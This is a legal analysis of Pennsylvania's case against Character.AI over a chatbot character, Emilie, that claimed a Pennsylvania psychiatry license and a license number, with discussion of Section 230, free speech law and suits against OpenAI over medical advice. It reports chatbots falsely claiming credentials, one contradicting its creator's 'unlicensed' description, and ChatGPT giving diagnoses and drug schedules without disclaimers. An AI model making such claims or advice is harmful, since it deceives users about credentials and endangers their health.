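Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI in California in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represent him, ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a nervous system disorder, wrote him a recovery plan and encouraged him to stay in a recliner. He then developed blood clots in both lungs, and his doctors thought immobility had probably caused them. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that ChatGPT is not designed to substitute for a healthcare provider (*ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026).

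The complaint alleges that Winters saw fewer disclaimers the longer he used ChatGPT. In October 2024, when he asked about numbness in his thigh, ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025, it was interpreting his prostate test results without that advice and offering to help with a treatment plan. Character.AI's fixed notice does not have this weakness, because the company puts it on the page instead of relying on the model to generate it.

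Winters has to prove more than Pennsylvania does. He is suing for negligence, and under California law a defendant's violation of a safety statute can create a presumption of carelessness, but he still has to show that the violation caused his injury. He relies on two statutes. One prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed person is providing the care, but it took effect around January 1, 2026, almost six months after his clots, so that part of his claim looks weak. The other, California's general ban on unlicensed medical practice, is much older.

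His lawyers also argue that ChatGPT held itself out as a medical professional through its confident tone and its use of his medical history. This argument is much harder to support than Pennsylvania's, since Emilie explicitly claimed to have a license. If a court accepted the argument, Character.AI could be liable even without license numbers, because almost any convincing doctor character would have the same tone.

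Two other suits involve deaths. One, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, alleges that ChatGPT "engaged in the unlicensed practice of medicine" by recommending drug doses to Sam Nelson, a university student. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* identifies the case as *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*. In the other, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive.

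These are all allegations, but they show a limit of the fiction defense, which at most answers the charge that a character falsely claimed to be a doctor. If Emilie had designed a drug schedule for a real patient, a notice on the screen would not have made the patient's seizures any less real. Pennsylvania's petition does not describe anything like that, which is why the company can rely so heavily on fiction in this case.

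### What lawyers expect

Law firms that have written about the case generally expect the disclaimers to be insufficient. Cooley says the statute's bar for a violation "appears low" because claiming to be authorized to practice medicine may be enough. Alston & Bird emphasizes how specific Emilie's claims were. McDermott's *Character flaw* concludes that disclaimers "are not a safe harbor." It also points out that the company may have enabled the false claims through its platform's design without writing them, which raises the separate question of who counts as the speaker.

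McDermott and Troutman Pepper Locke both base their warnings partly on Pennsylvania's decision to sue despite the disclaimers. That decision shows what the state's lawyers think, but a judge may disagree. The firms also have a reason to be cautious, since they advise companies on how to avoid being sued. Troutman Pepper Locke leaves the outcome open and expects the courts to face "a host of novel legal issues."

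The Petrie-Flom Center analysis leaves open whether disclaimers can overcome a character's contrary claims. It focuses more on how little the answer may matter in other cases, since companies can train their chatbots to stop claiming licenses and already have good reason to. Regulators would then have to show that a chatbot's conversation was itself the practice of medicine, and a ruling about Emilie's license number would do little to help them.

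## Who is responsible for the claim: the user, the AI model or the company?

Character Technologies is probably responsible for Emilie's claim to a Pennsylvania license, because its own AI model most likely generated the claim during the chat. The user who created Emilie probably wrote the words "Doctor of psychiatry," and federal law may protect the company from liability for those. "User-created" therefore fairly describes Emilie's page, but probably not the statements that matter most to the case. This conclusion could change if Emilie's unpublished instructions contain the license claim.

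### How users create characters and the model writes replies

Creating a character takes little writing. The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint to regulators in all 50 states, describes a single screen with fields for a name, tagline, description, greeting, voice and search tags. Character.AI's guide for creators, *Character Book*, describes a quick mode that takes less than a minute and an advanced mode with more powerful tools. ClickUp's *How to Write Effective Character AI Prompts*, a software vendor's guide, also lists a long description and a "Definition" field for sample dialogue. In 2026, Character.AI began testing Lorebook, which lets creators attach backstories, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*.

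A chat then works like this:

1. The character's greeting appears, exactly as the creator typed it.
2. The user writes a message.
3. The company's software combines that message with other text into a prompt, which is the input to the LLM. Groeneveld, in *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, a Chinese translation of a post on the company's prompt design, lists the character, the type of chat, the user's persona and attributes, pinned memories and the entire conversation so far.
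4. The LLM predicts a reply, and the site displays it under the character's name.
5. The reply joins the conversation history and so becomes part of the next prompt.

Other users can read a character's tagline and greeting as the creator wrote them, but the rest of the creator's text only influences what the model writes. The company decides how to train the model and assemble the prompts, and the state's lawyers call the model "Respondent's LLM."

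The last step lets false details build on one another. Once Emilie had claimed to hold a Pennsylvania license, the model predicted its next reply from text that included that claim, and a license number was a natural continuation.

### Which of Emilie's claims did a person write?

In its petition, the Pennsylvania Department of State distinguishes the description on Emilie's page from the replies the investigator received. The department does not say who wrote either, but the way the site works suggests who wrote each.

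| Detail | Where it appeared | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctor of psychiatry" | Character's page | Creator |
| "You are her patient" | Character's page | Creator |
| Mention of depression and offer of an assessment | Replies | Model, following the creator's premise |
| Imperial College London, seven years of practice, UK registration | Replies | Model or the creator's hidden instructions |
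| Pennsylvania license and "stint in Philadelphia" | Reply to a question about Pennsylvania | Probably the model |
| License number PS306189 | Reply | Probably the model |

Troutman Pepper Locke and Smith both write that Emilie said it could prescribe medication, but in the petition Emilie says only that it could do an assessment.

Emilie's hidden instructions have not been published, so it is unknown whether any of the details in its replies came from a person. The British details fit together well. A creator may have written them as a backstory, or the model may have started with one detail and kept the rest consistent. But the Pennsylvania license came up only when the investigator asked about his home state, and someone inventing a London-trained psychiatrist would have had little reason to prepare a Pennsylvania license number.

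An experiment by the Consumer Federation of America shows that the model can contradict a character's creator. The group made a "Trauma therapist" character and described it as unlicensed. When a tester asked about licenses, the character said it was licensed in North Carolina and gave the number 5255. The group found nobody with that number in the state's social work register.

This was one exchange with one character, and the tester asked a leading question, which included the remark that the user "was glad to see you are a licensed therapist." But worried patients ask leading questions too, and the creator's instruction did not prevent the false answer.

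The state could test Emilie in a similar way by asking the same question in several new chats. If Emilie gave PS306189 every time, the number would probably be in the creator's instructions. If the number changed, the model would almost certainly be generating it. The petition describes only one chat, but the company could show where the number came from by producing the instructions.

### Can a company be the "person" who claims a license?

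The Medical Practice Act's bans apply to any "person" who is not a medical doctor, but an AI model is not legally a person. It cannot apply for a license, own property or answer a lawsuit, so a court that blamed the model alone would have no one it could order to stop.

According to Mike Masnick's report on Techdirt's *negligence* page, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in August 2026 that a person, not an AI agent, is the one "accessing" a computer under federal hacking law. Masnick writes that the challenge is to work out which person. The ruling does not interpret medical licensing law, but its logic applies to Emilie, whose words must also be attributable to a person for anyone to have broken the law by writing them.

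The provisions quoted in Pennsylvania's petition do not define "person," but the state's general rules for interpreting statutes define it to include corporations unless the context clearly indicates otherwise. TechTarget accordingly describes the Act as covering "individuals or entities."

The company could argue that the context does indicate otherwise, because an injunction under section 422.38 lasts until the respondent "has been duly licensed," and a corporation cannot meet the educational requirements for a medical license. But this argument would exempt every corporation from a ban that applies to every unlicensed individual, which the legislature probably did not intend. The section's references to "him" don't help the company either, because the same general rules extend masculine words to the neuter.

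### Is allowing a claim the same as making it?

The state's lawyers create a harder problem by describing the company's role in two ways. In one paragraph, they write that the company practices medicine "by allowing an AI system character to engage in conversations" in which the character holds itself out as a doctor. In a later one, they write that the company did so "through the use of its artificial intelligence system." The first wording suggests that the company only permitted the character's conduct, while the second suggests that the company acted through the AI.

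Lawyers outside the case differ on whether the suit attributes the claim to the chatbot or to the company. Cooley's *AI Chatbots Medical Claims Draw Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) describes the central allegation as being that the company "permitted" the chatbot to hold itself out as a psychiatrist. Troutman Pepper Locke instead describes an allegation that the company itself claimed to have a license.

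The difference matters because none of the Act's four bans mentions allowing someone else to practice or claim a license. A landlord who rents an office to a fake doctor is not practicing medicine, even if he knows the tenant displays diplomas. Because Pennsylvania courts read penal provisions strictly, Character.AI could argue that its role is at most like the landlord's.

The landlord comparison is weak because a tenant is a separate person, and no other person typed Emilie's messages. If a human impostor had typed them, the impostor would have made the claim and the company would only have hosted it. Instead, the company's model generated them on the company's computers in answer to a customer's question. That makes the company more like a clinic whose answering machine plays a message saying that callers have reached a licensed doctor.

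The company could reply that nobody at Character.AI chose Emilie's words, whereas a clinic chooses the words on its answering machine. This difference would matter mainly if the state had to prove intent. The company also chose to let a model answer users without a person checking each reply.

A federal judge in California rejected a similar excuse in *Bouck v. Meta*, a 2026 case about fraudulent investment ads. Meta argued that software had reviewed the ads, so no human had seen how suspicious they looked. The judge responded, "It was Meta's decision to use technological review tools to screen ads" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). Law professor Eric Goldman criticizes the judge for not examining more carefully when a machine can be said to "know" something. His criticism is reasonable, but it matters less in Pennsylvania, where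 the state does not appear to need to prove knowledge.

Other officials have described the company's role more directly. Governor Shapiro spoke of companies that "deploy AI tools that mislead people," as Levy reported. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), in a separate suit over Character.AI's treatment of children, alleges that the company "designed, built, marketed, and distributed" the chatbot. Pennsylvania's case would be stronger if it dropped "allowing" and relied on similar language and its own phrase "through the use of."

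The company is also the only party that can fix the problem across the site. Emilie's creator could delete Emilie, but the investigator's search for "psychiatry" returned many other characters, so an order against the creator would achieve little. The company's ability to fix the problem does not prove that it broke the law, since a court can't pick a defendant for convenience.

### What Section 230 protects

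The company's claim that users create its characters would have the most legal force under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. It provides that an online service shall not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider." In the standard example, given by Reason magazine, a person who defames someone on Facebook is responsible and Meta is not.

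The law has no exception for state licensing boards. It bars suits under any inconsistent state law, which can include suits that seek only an injunction. Pennsylvania's main accusation treats the company as a speaker, because holding oneself out as a doctor means conveying a message. The defense would therefore depend on whether someone else provided that message.

Section 230 defines an information content provider as any person or entity responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so two parties can be responsible for the same text. Character.AI could lose its immunity if it helped create the unlawful part, even if it proved that a user created Emilie.

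Reading "in part" too broadly would destroy the law's protection, because every website does something to its users' posts, even if it only chooses the font. The Ninth Circuit dealt with this problem in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a case about a website for finding roommates. The site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and let them choose roommates by the same traits. Fair housing groups argued that this was illegal discrimination.

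The court ruled that a website loses its immunity when it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the content. Roommates.com had written the questions, required users to answer them and used the answers to filter searches, so Section 230 did not protect it for those features. It was immune for an "Additional Comments" box, where users could write whatever they liked. The court also gave the example of an editor who makes a user's message defamatory by removing the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a work of art.

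### How Section 230 would apply to Emilie

Section 230 probably protects the company from liability for the description on Emilie's page. If a user typed "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient" into a blank field, the company did no more than Roommates.com did with its comments box. The company would usually keep this protection even if it knew that such descriptions existed. Courts have applied the immunity even to services that received complaints about a post, beginning with a 1997 case against AOL (mentioned in Nolan, 2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*).

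This could weaken the state's argument that the title alone is a violation, because the clearest title in the petition is the one on the page. The state would do better to rely on the replies, where Emilie also called itself a doctor and claimed a specialty in psychiatry.

The replies are much harder for the company to defend. The unlawful element is the claim to a license, and if the creator did not write that claim, the company's model did. That is a material contribution under almost any reading of *Roommates.com*. The model contributed more than the editor who deletes "not" from a user's message, because it generated the whole sentence.

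The answer might differ if the creator had written the exact license number in Emilie's instructions and told the character to give it when asked. The model would then have been repeating a user's text, and the company could reasonably argue that it was only passing the text on. It is also possible that the creator wrote only that Emilie was "licensed" and the model added Pennsylvania and the number. The company would probably lose that argument for the added details, since claiming a specific license in the user's own state makes the reply look like a real credential.

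The model answered yes when the investigator asked whether Emilie was licensed in Pennsylvania. The investigator could also be considered a source of the claim, because he mentioned Pennsylvania first and his messages were part of the prompt. But if asking a question made someone responsible for the answer, a company could avoid liability for nearly anything its chatbot told a customer.

AI companies may also argue that a chatbot only "remixes" the human writing it learned from. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail when the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it. The petition does not state whether the license number in this case, PS306189, which has a psychologist's prefix, belongs to a real psychologist. But even if it does, and the model learned it from a public list, nobody had previously written that it was Emilie's license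 to practice medicine.

The company's terms don't settle who is responsible either. According to the Consumer Federation of America, they nominally give users ownership of their characters while granting the company a perpetual license to do almost anything with them. But ownership determines who can use the text, while Section 230 protection depends on who created it.

### What courts have said about AI-generated content

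No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a company from liability for its chatbot's own statements. When Nolan reported on the issue in October 2025, no court had ruled on AI-generated content. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* still called the treatment of generative AI features an issue of first impression, meaning courts had yet to resolve it.

The closest decision is *Bouck*, in which the plaintiffs alleged that scammers used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool to generate text and images for ads promoting Chinese penny stocks. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. Goldman quotes the judge's reasoning that the tool would not have produced the language "without the inspiration from the scammers," but that the language was "still the creation of Meta."

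On the same day, the judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms spread the scammers' ads. Meta kept its immunity for spreading someone else's content, but not for allegedly generating new content. The same distinction would treat Character.AI's display of Emilie's page differently from its generation of her replies.

*Bouck* is a useful precedent for Pennsylvania, but not a strong one. The judge assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, and left open whether Meta's contribution was actually material. The decision concerned an advertising tool and does not bind a Pennsylvania court.

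The plaintiffs also lost in the end. In June, the judge dismissed the case because a federal statute bars many state-law suits over false statements about securities. The plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped write the ads, which made their case one about Meta's own false statements and brought it under that statute. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. Pennsylvania does not face this problem, because it needs the court to find that the company, through its model, made the claim, both to defeat Section 230 and to win under the licensing law.

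Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that *Bouck* was wrong. They say a generative tool is "content neutral" because its output depends on what the user enters and it works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. Nolan quotes Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer, who says some courts might accept this kind of reasoning. But Walke thinks the text of Section 230 supports the opposite conclusion, since the output comes from the platform's own code and product.

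The neutrality argument is strongest when a user chooses to do something unlawful and the tool complies, as when a scammer requests a fraudulent ad. But a tool can treat all users alike and still add unlawful content that none of them requested. On the known facts, no user asked Emilie to claim a false license. The investigator asked whether Emilie was licensed, and the model generated the false claim that it was.

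*Ryan v. X Corp.*, a December 2024 decision from the same federal district, is more favorable to AI companies. According to Crowell & Moring, the court held that a website could use generative AI to moderate posts without losing its immunity. The ruling would help Character.AI if the state complained about how it filters characters' descriptions, but it has little to do with who wrote a character's reply.

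Pennsylvania could also cite *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a decision by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. The court denied TikTok immunity for recommending a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, even though a user had made the video. Pennsylvania's state courts don't have to follow the decision, but they may find it persuasive.

*Anderson* fits Emilie less well than it first appears, because the court suggested that the result might have been different if the child had searched for the video, and the investigator found Emilie through a search. The state would have a better argument about characters that the company promotes. After testing Character.AI, the Consumer Federation of America received emails recommending 10 therapist characters.

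In April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court allowed the state to sue Meta over design features that allegedly encourage compulsive use by children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026). The ruling was not about AI, but a state could also challenge the design of a chatbot that claims credentials. Pennsylvania's current petition is about what Emilie wrote, so the state would have to change its case to rely on this ruling.

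The legal trend is unfavorable to the company. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarizes an article finding that courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity when companies ask them to dismiss a case early. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* notes that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a hearing that the law would not protect AI chatbots, although such a remark has no legal force. Reason takes a similar view, calling the chatbot "the speaker." But the statute requires a "person or entity," so the legal speaker would have to be the company behind the chatbot.

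A German court reached that result without having to consider Section 230, an American law. Glyn Moody reports on Techdirt's *liability* page that the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI-written search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they linked the publishers to scams, a connection that appeared in none of the cited sources. Character.AI's model may likewise have generated Emilie's license number rather than copied it from a source.

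### Has Character.AI used this defense?

There is no public record of Character Technologies invoking Section 230 in any case over its chatbots. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on the Florida mother's lawsuit, told Nolan in October 2025 that the company had raised several defenses there but not Section 230. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reported the same month that nobody had invoked the law in the chatbot cases. In January 2026, the company agreed to settle the Florida suit, so that case is unlikely to produce a ruling on Section 230.

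Furlong took the company's silence on Section 230 as a sign that it knew the defense was weak. That is plausible, but he was working for the other side, and the silence may have another explanation. In the Florida case, the company argued that the First Amendment barred the claims because they attacked expressive speech. It would have been awkward to defend a chatbot's output as expression while insisting that the company had no part in creating it. Defendants can make inconsistent arguments in the alternative, so the company can still raise Section 230 in Pennsylvania.

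Congress has considered legislation on who is responsible. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting. In 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue developers. It does not appear to have passed, and it would help injured users more than it would help a medical board that has no injured user to cite.

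New York's pending bill, S7263A, is more direct and would make chatbot operators liable, as Dechert explains. A similar law in Pennsylvania would remove the argument over "allowing." But a state cannot override the federal immunity in Section 230, so a court would still have to decide whether the chatbot's words came from the operator or from someone else.

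## Does free speech law protect a chatbot that says it is a licensed doctor?

Free speech law probably does not protect Emilie's claim to hold a Pennsylvania license, at least when a user sincerely wants to know. It does protect most of what fictional doctors say, which limits what a court could order Character.AI to do. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts the government's power over speech, matters even if the state is right about the Medical Practice Act, because a statute can be unconstitutional when applied to a statement it covers.

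The First Amendment protects novels, films and plays, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2011 that it protects video games too. A screenwriter can give a fraudulent surgeon a fake diploma without breaking any law. Character.AI could argue that its chats are the same kind of fiction, which would make Emilie's false credentials part of a story and prevent the state from holding the company liable for them. The company has not publicly made this argument in Pennsylvania, but it made a broader one in Florida.

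### Garcia v. Character Technologies

On October 22, 2024, Megan Garcia brought the Florida suit over her son's death against the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized the allegations in the main ruling in the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. He chatted mostly with characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, but also with one described as a "licensed CBT therapist." Garcia alleged that the app was a defective product, that the company was negligent, and that it deceived users with characters that claimed to be real people and, in some cases, licensed mental health professionals.

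In January 2025, Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit, as she noted in testimony to a US Senate committee (Garcia, 2025). According to Courthouse News, the company cited earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Its lawyer, Jonathan Blavin, wrote, "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bars such claims." The American Enterprise Institute's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that the company also argued that its users have a right to receive speech, which the changes Garcia wanted the court to order would violate. Relying on users' rights was shrewd, because a chatbot has no constitutional rights and nobody at the company chooses its replies.

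In an order signed May 20, 2025, Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

Character.AI had compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, but Conway wanted to know how they were similar. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and she thought the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same. She thought the chatbot's output looked more like the automated content moderation that Justice Amy Coney Barrett discussed in a 2024 opinion. Barrett had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform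 tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts those are.

She refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds before the parties had gathered evidence. She did not rule out that a chatbot's output is speech, and the company could have raised the argument again later. Her ruling does not bind Pennsylvania's courts.

The rest of the order is of limited help to Pennsylvania. Conway allowed the product liability claims only where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. Pennsylvania objects to what Emilie wrote, so it cannot easily present its case as one about design. Conway also allowed the deception claim, pointing to characters labeled "Psychologist" and "Therapist." Those characters are closer to Emilie, but Conway observed that Garcia never specifically alleged that her son believed they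 were licensed. The claim survived because he allegedly believed the characters he talked to were real.

### The criticism and the settlement

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil liberties group, objected strongly to the ruling. Its page on the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the First Amendment analysis "cursory." Conway spent only about five of her 49 pages on whether the output was speech. FIRE also supported the company's request for permission to appeal immediately, which a federal court can grant when settling a debatable legal question early might significantly speed up a case.

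FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway had presumed the output was not expressive and had overlooked some of the people whose rights were at stake. It also warned that early decisions about a new medium can become "defaults" for decades. The digital rights group EFF argues that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticize it.

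That is a serious objection to any rule that chatbot output is never speech, but a weaker one to Conway's order, because she left the question open and faulted the company for not developing its analogies. On the other side, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that LLM output lacks human intent and should not count as speech. It compared the issue to copyright law, which does not protect works that no human created.

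Neither position fits Emilie neatly. The premise of a psychiatrist talking to her patient was a human expressive choice. But the license claim, which probably came from the model, has the least human expression behind it and is what the state most objects to. To defend that claim, the company would have to rely mainly on the user's right to receive it. A user enjoying a story has a real interest in an uninterrupted scene, but a right to receive a false answer is of little use to someone who sincerely asks whether a doctor is licensed.

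The Florida case ended without resolving any of this. The parties told the court on January 7, 2026 that they had agreed in principle to a mediated settlement, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court records (Moen, 2026). On October 15, three days after the company filed for bankruptcy, Garcia dismissed her case with prejudice, which means she cannot bring the same claims again. The settlement terms do not appear on the public docket. In a court filing, another family describes its own agreement as part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants.

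Later cases have not settled the question. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights* reported in July 2026 that courts had yet to give definitive guidance, and Moen's survey, which runs to October 25, lists Conway's order as the one substantive ruling in the chatbot-harm cases it covers. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and is asking a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

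A Pennsylvania judge could assume that Emilie's replies are speech and ask only whether the state may restrict them anyway, which may be easier than deciding whether they are speech. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* that many chatbot outputs deserve protection. But in a companion article, *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons says a law can still punish output whose content falls outside the First Amendment. Coleman (2026), in slides for Kentucky legislators that stress the rights of AI developers and users, likewise recommends using existing fraud and consumer protection law against AI-related harms.

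### Can a state punish a lie about oneself?

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, falsely said at a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. A federal law, the Stolen Valor Act, made that lie a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three.

No opinion had a majority. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the government's argument that false statements have no protection simply because they are false. He thought true speech was the proper remedy for Alvarez's lie and suggested the government could publish a database of medal winners. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied a less demanding test and thought a narrower law might survive, such as one aimed at lies likely to cause specific harm.

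*Alvarez* gives Character.AI a good starting point. Like the defendant in that case, Emilie falsely claimed something that only a government can grant. Pennsylvania already has a public register of licenses, where people can check a claim to be a doctor just as they could check a claim to a medal in the database Justice Kennedy suggested. The company says it also posts its own correction in every chat.

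But Kennedy's opinion left room for laws against fraud, including lies told to get money or a job. He also distinguished laws against impersonating government officials, which protect the integrity of government. Pennsylvania could argue that a false claim to a medical license similarly invokes the state's authority, because a license is the state's assurance that a person is competent to treat patients.

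The fraud exception does not fit the petition well. Fraud normally requires a knowing lie, an intent to mislead, and a victim who relied on the lie, and the state alleges none of these. That helps the state under the Medical Practice Act but hurts it under the First Amendment, because strict proof requirements help keep fraud law from punishing innocent speech. The comparison with laws against impersonating officials is also imperfect, because a doctor is not an official. Breyer also noted that impersonation laws typically focus on acts rather than mere words and may require proof that someone was deceived into acting.

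The state's better answer is that people act differently on the two kinds of claim. Alvarez's listeners might have admired him more than he deserved, but a patient who believes a false doctor may take a drug or stop taking one. Kennedy's remedy also suits a public meeting, where reporters and neighbors can expose a lie, but nobody else is present in a private chat with Emilie. If the user asks whether the notice is right, the model may contradict it.

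### Does it matter that the speech is medical?

In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection, although states have often argued that they need more freedom to regulate what professionals say. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics to post information about state-funded services, including abortion, and unlicensed centers to disclose that they were unlicensed. The Court ruled against both requirements.

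Under *NIFLA*, even a remedy as mild as ordering Character.AI to display "not a licensed professional" could raise a free speech problem, because the notice California required of unlicensed centers was similar. The Court objected that California had shown only a hypothetical need for the notice and had made it too burdensome by requiring it in advertisements in as many as 13 languages. Pennsylvania has at least one documented false claim to a license, and Character.AI would struggle to call the burden excessive because it already puts a similar notice on some characters.

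The US Supreme Court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, a month before Pennsylvania sued. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who treats clients only through conversation, challenged a state law that barred counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the lower courts had not examined the law rigorously enough as applied to her, and sent the case back.

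Colorado had argued that it was regulating treatment, even though the treatment consisted of words. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that the First Amendment "is no word game." A law that mostly regulates conduct still regulates speech when the state applies it to someone who only speaks. Laws that restrict speech because of its content generally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

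Character.AI could use much of this reasoning, because Emilie only produced words. NetChoice, a technology industry group, already reads *Chiles* as stopping states from relabeling an AI system's recommendations as "business conduct." Bloomberg Government's critical commentary *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision "dramatically shrinks" the power to limit what professionals say.

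The decision is less helpful on the license claim. Colorado allowed counselors to express one view of sexuality and gender to young clients and prohibited the opposite view. A ban on false license claims doesn't favor a viewpoint, because whether Emilie has a license is a matter of record. Gorsuch also distinguished Colorado's law from traditional licensing laws, which set the qualifications a person needs before practicing, and the rule Pennsylvania is enforcing is about qualifications.

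Pennsylvania can also point to the longer history of medical licensing. The Supreme Court noted that the first state bill to license counselors apparently dated from 1976, which was too recent to establish a tradition. Medical licensing is much older, and the Court upheld West Virginia's system in 1889. That history supports the power to keep unlicensed people from practicing. It is less clear whether it also supports banning every false claim to a license, including one inside a story.

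Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a health care law that restricted content without favoring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question." She suggested that such laws may not need the strictest review when they pose no real danger of suppressing ideas. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have given states more room than Kagan suggested. The other six justices did not say how they would treat such a law.

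Challenges to laws about professional titles may give courts an early chance to answer this question. CIR, a public interest law firm, is challenging a Louisiana law that bars licensed counselors from describing their work as "psychology" or "psychological." Its clients are trauma therapists who say those words are accurate. A victory would make it harder for states to restrict who can use professional terms, but it would do little to protect a character that claims a nonexistent license.

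Pennsylvania also has an argument that does not depend on treating medical speech as special. The Court accepts restrictions on speech closely tied to separately unlawful conduct, such as offers to sell contraband. The state could say that Emilie's license claim was part of an offer to practice medicine illegally, because it followed an offer to assess the investigator for depression. The company would reply that the words assisted no unlawful conduct, since the petition quotes no actual diagnosis or treatment. The state would have a much easier argument if a character had gone on to treat someone.

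### Three possible orders

Even if the state can restrict Emilie's claim to be a licensed doctor, the wording of an injunction matters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's request is broad and could lead to at least three different orders.

| Possible order | What it would stop in Emilie's chat | Fiction it could also stop |
|---|---|---|
| No character may claim a real license | The Pennsylvania license and its number | A surgeon in a hospital drama who mentions being licensed in Pennsylvania |
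| No character may offer an assessment | The offer to assess the user for depression | A psychiatrist interviewing a patient whom the user invented |
| No character may be a doctor | The whole character | Dr. Watson, an army medic, a doctor in a romance |

A ban on license claims is the easiest restriction to defend. A character could still be a psychiatrist, work in a hospital and diagnose an imaginary patient. Few stories need a character to claim a current license from a real state, and fewer need the character to give a license number. The state has a very strong interest in keeping people from mistaking unlicensed advisers for doctors, and a court can check whether a license exists without judging anyone's opinions.

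Even this order would restrict some ordinary fiction. A user might be writing about a disgraced surgeon who insists that her Pennsylvania license is still valid. A novelist could print that line, and the company could reasonably ask why it becomes illegal when a user writes the scene with a chatbot. The state answers that a chatbot, unlike a novel, can respond to someone who asks whether it can treat them.

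That answer justifies a ban only on claims made to a user who is sincerely asking. Because the model cannot reliably tell such a user from a playful one, the company would have to block the claim for both. This would restrict fiction only slightly, since the surgeon could still boast about her career or work in an invented city, while a false answer to a sincere question could affect someone's medical care. A disclaimer would restrict less speech than a ban, so under strict scrutiny the state would also have to show that a disclaimer is not enough. It would need evidence about users to show this, and the petition contains none.

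**A ban on offering assessments** has more to do with patient safety but creates a harder speech problem. An assessment for depression consists largely of questions about mood, sleep and energy. A friend can ask the same questions, and they can appear in a self-help book. After *Chiles*, Pennsylvania could not avoid the First Amendment by calling the questions a medical procedure. In that case, Colorado conceded that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice it prohibited licensed counselors from giving.

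The state would reply that it can still decide who may practice medicine. Jackson's dissent quotes Justice Byron White, who wrote in 1985 that a profession is not exempt from regulation just because it "entails speech." White distinguished general publications from the work of professionals who take on a client's affairs and exercise judgment about that client's needs. An offer to evaluate a particular user's symptoms and decide whether medication might help is closer to professional judgment than to a book. But a ban on every "assessment" would also cover a user who writes a therapy scene for an invented patient. The order would have a good chance of surviving only if it targeted evaluations of a real user's health that a character presents as medical care.

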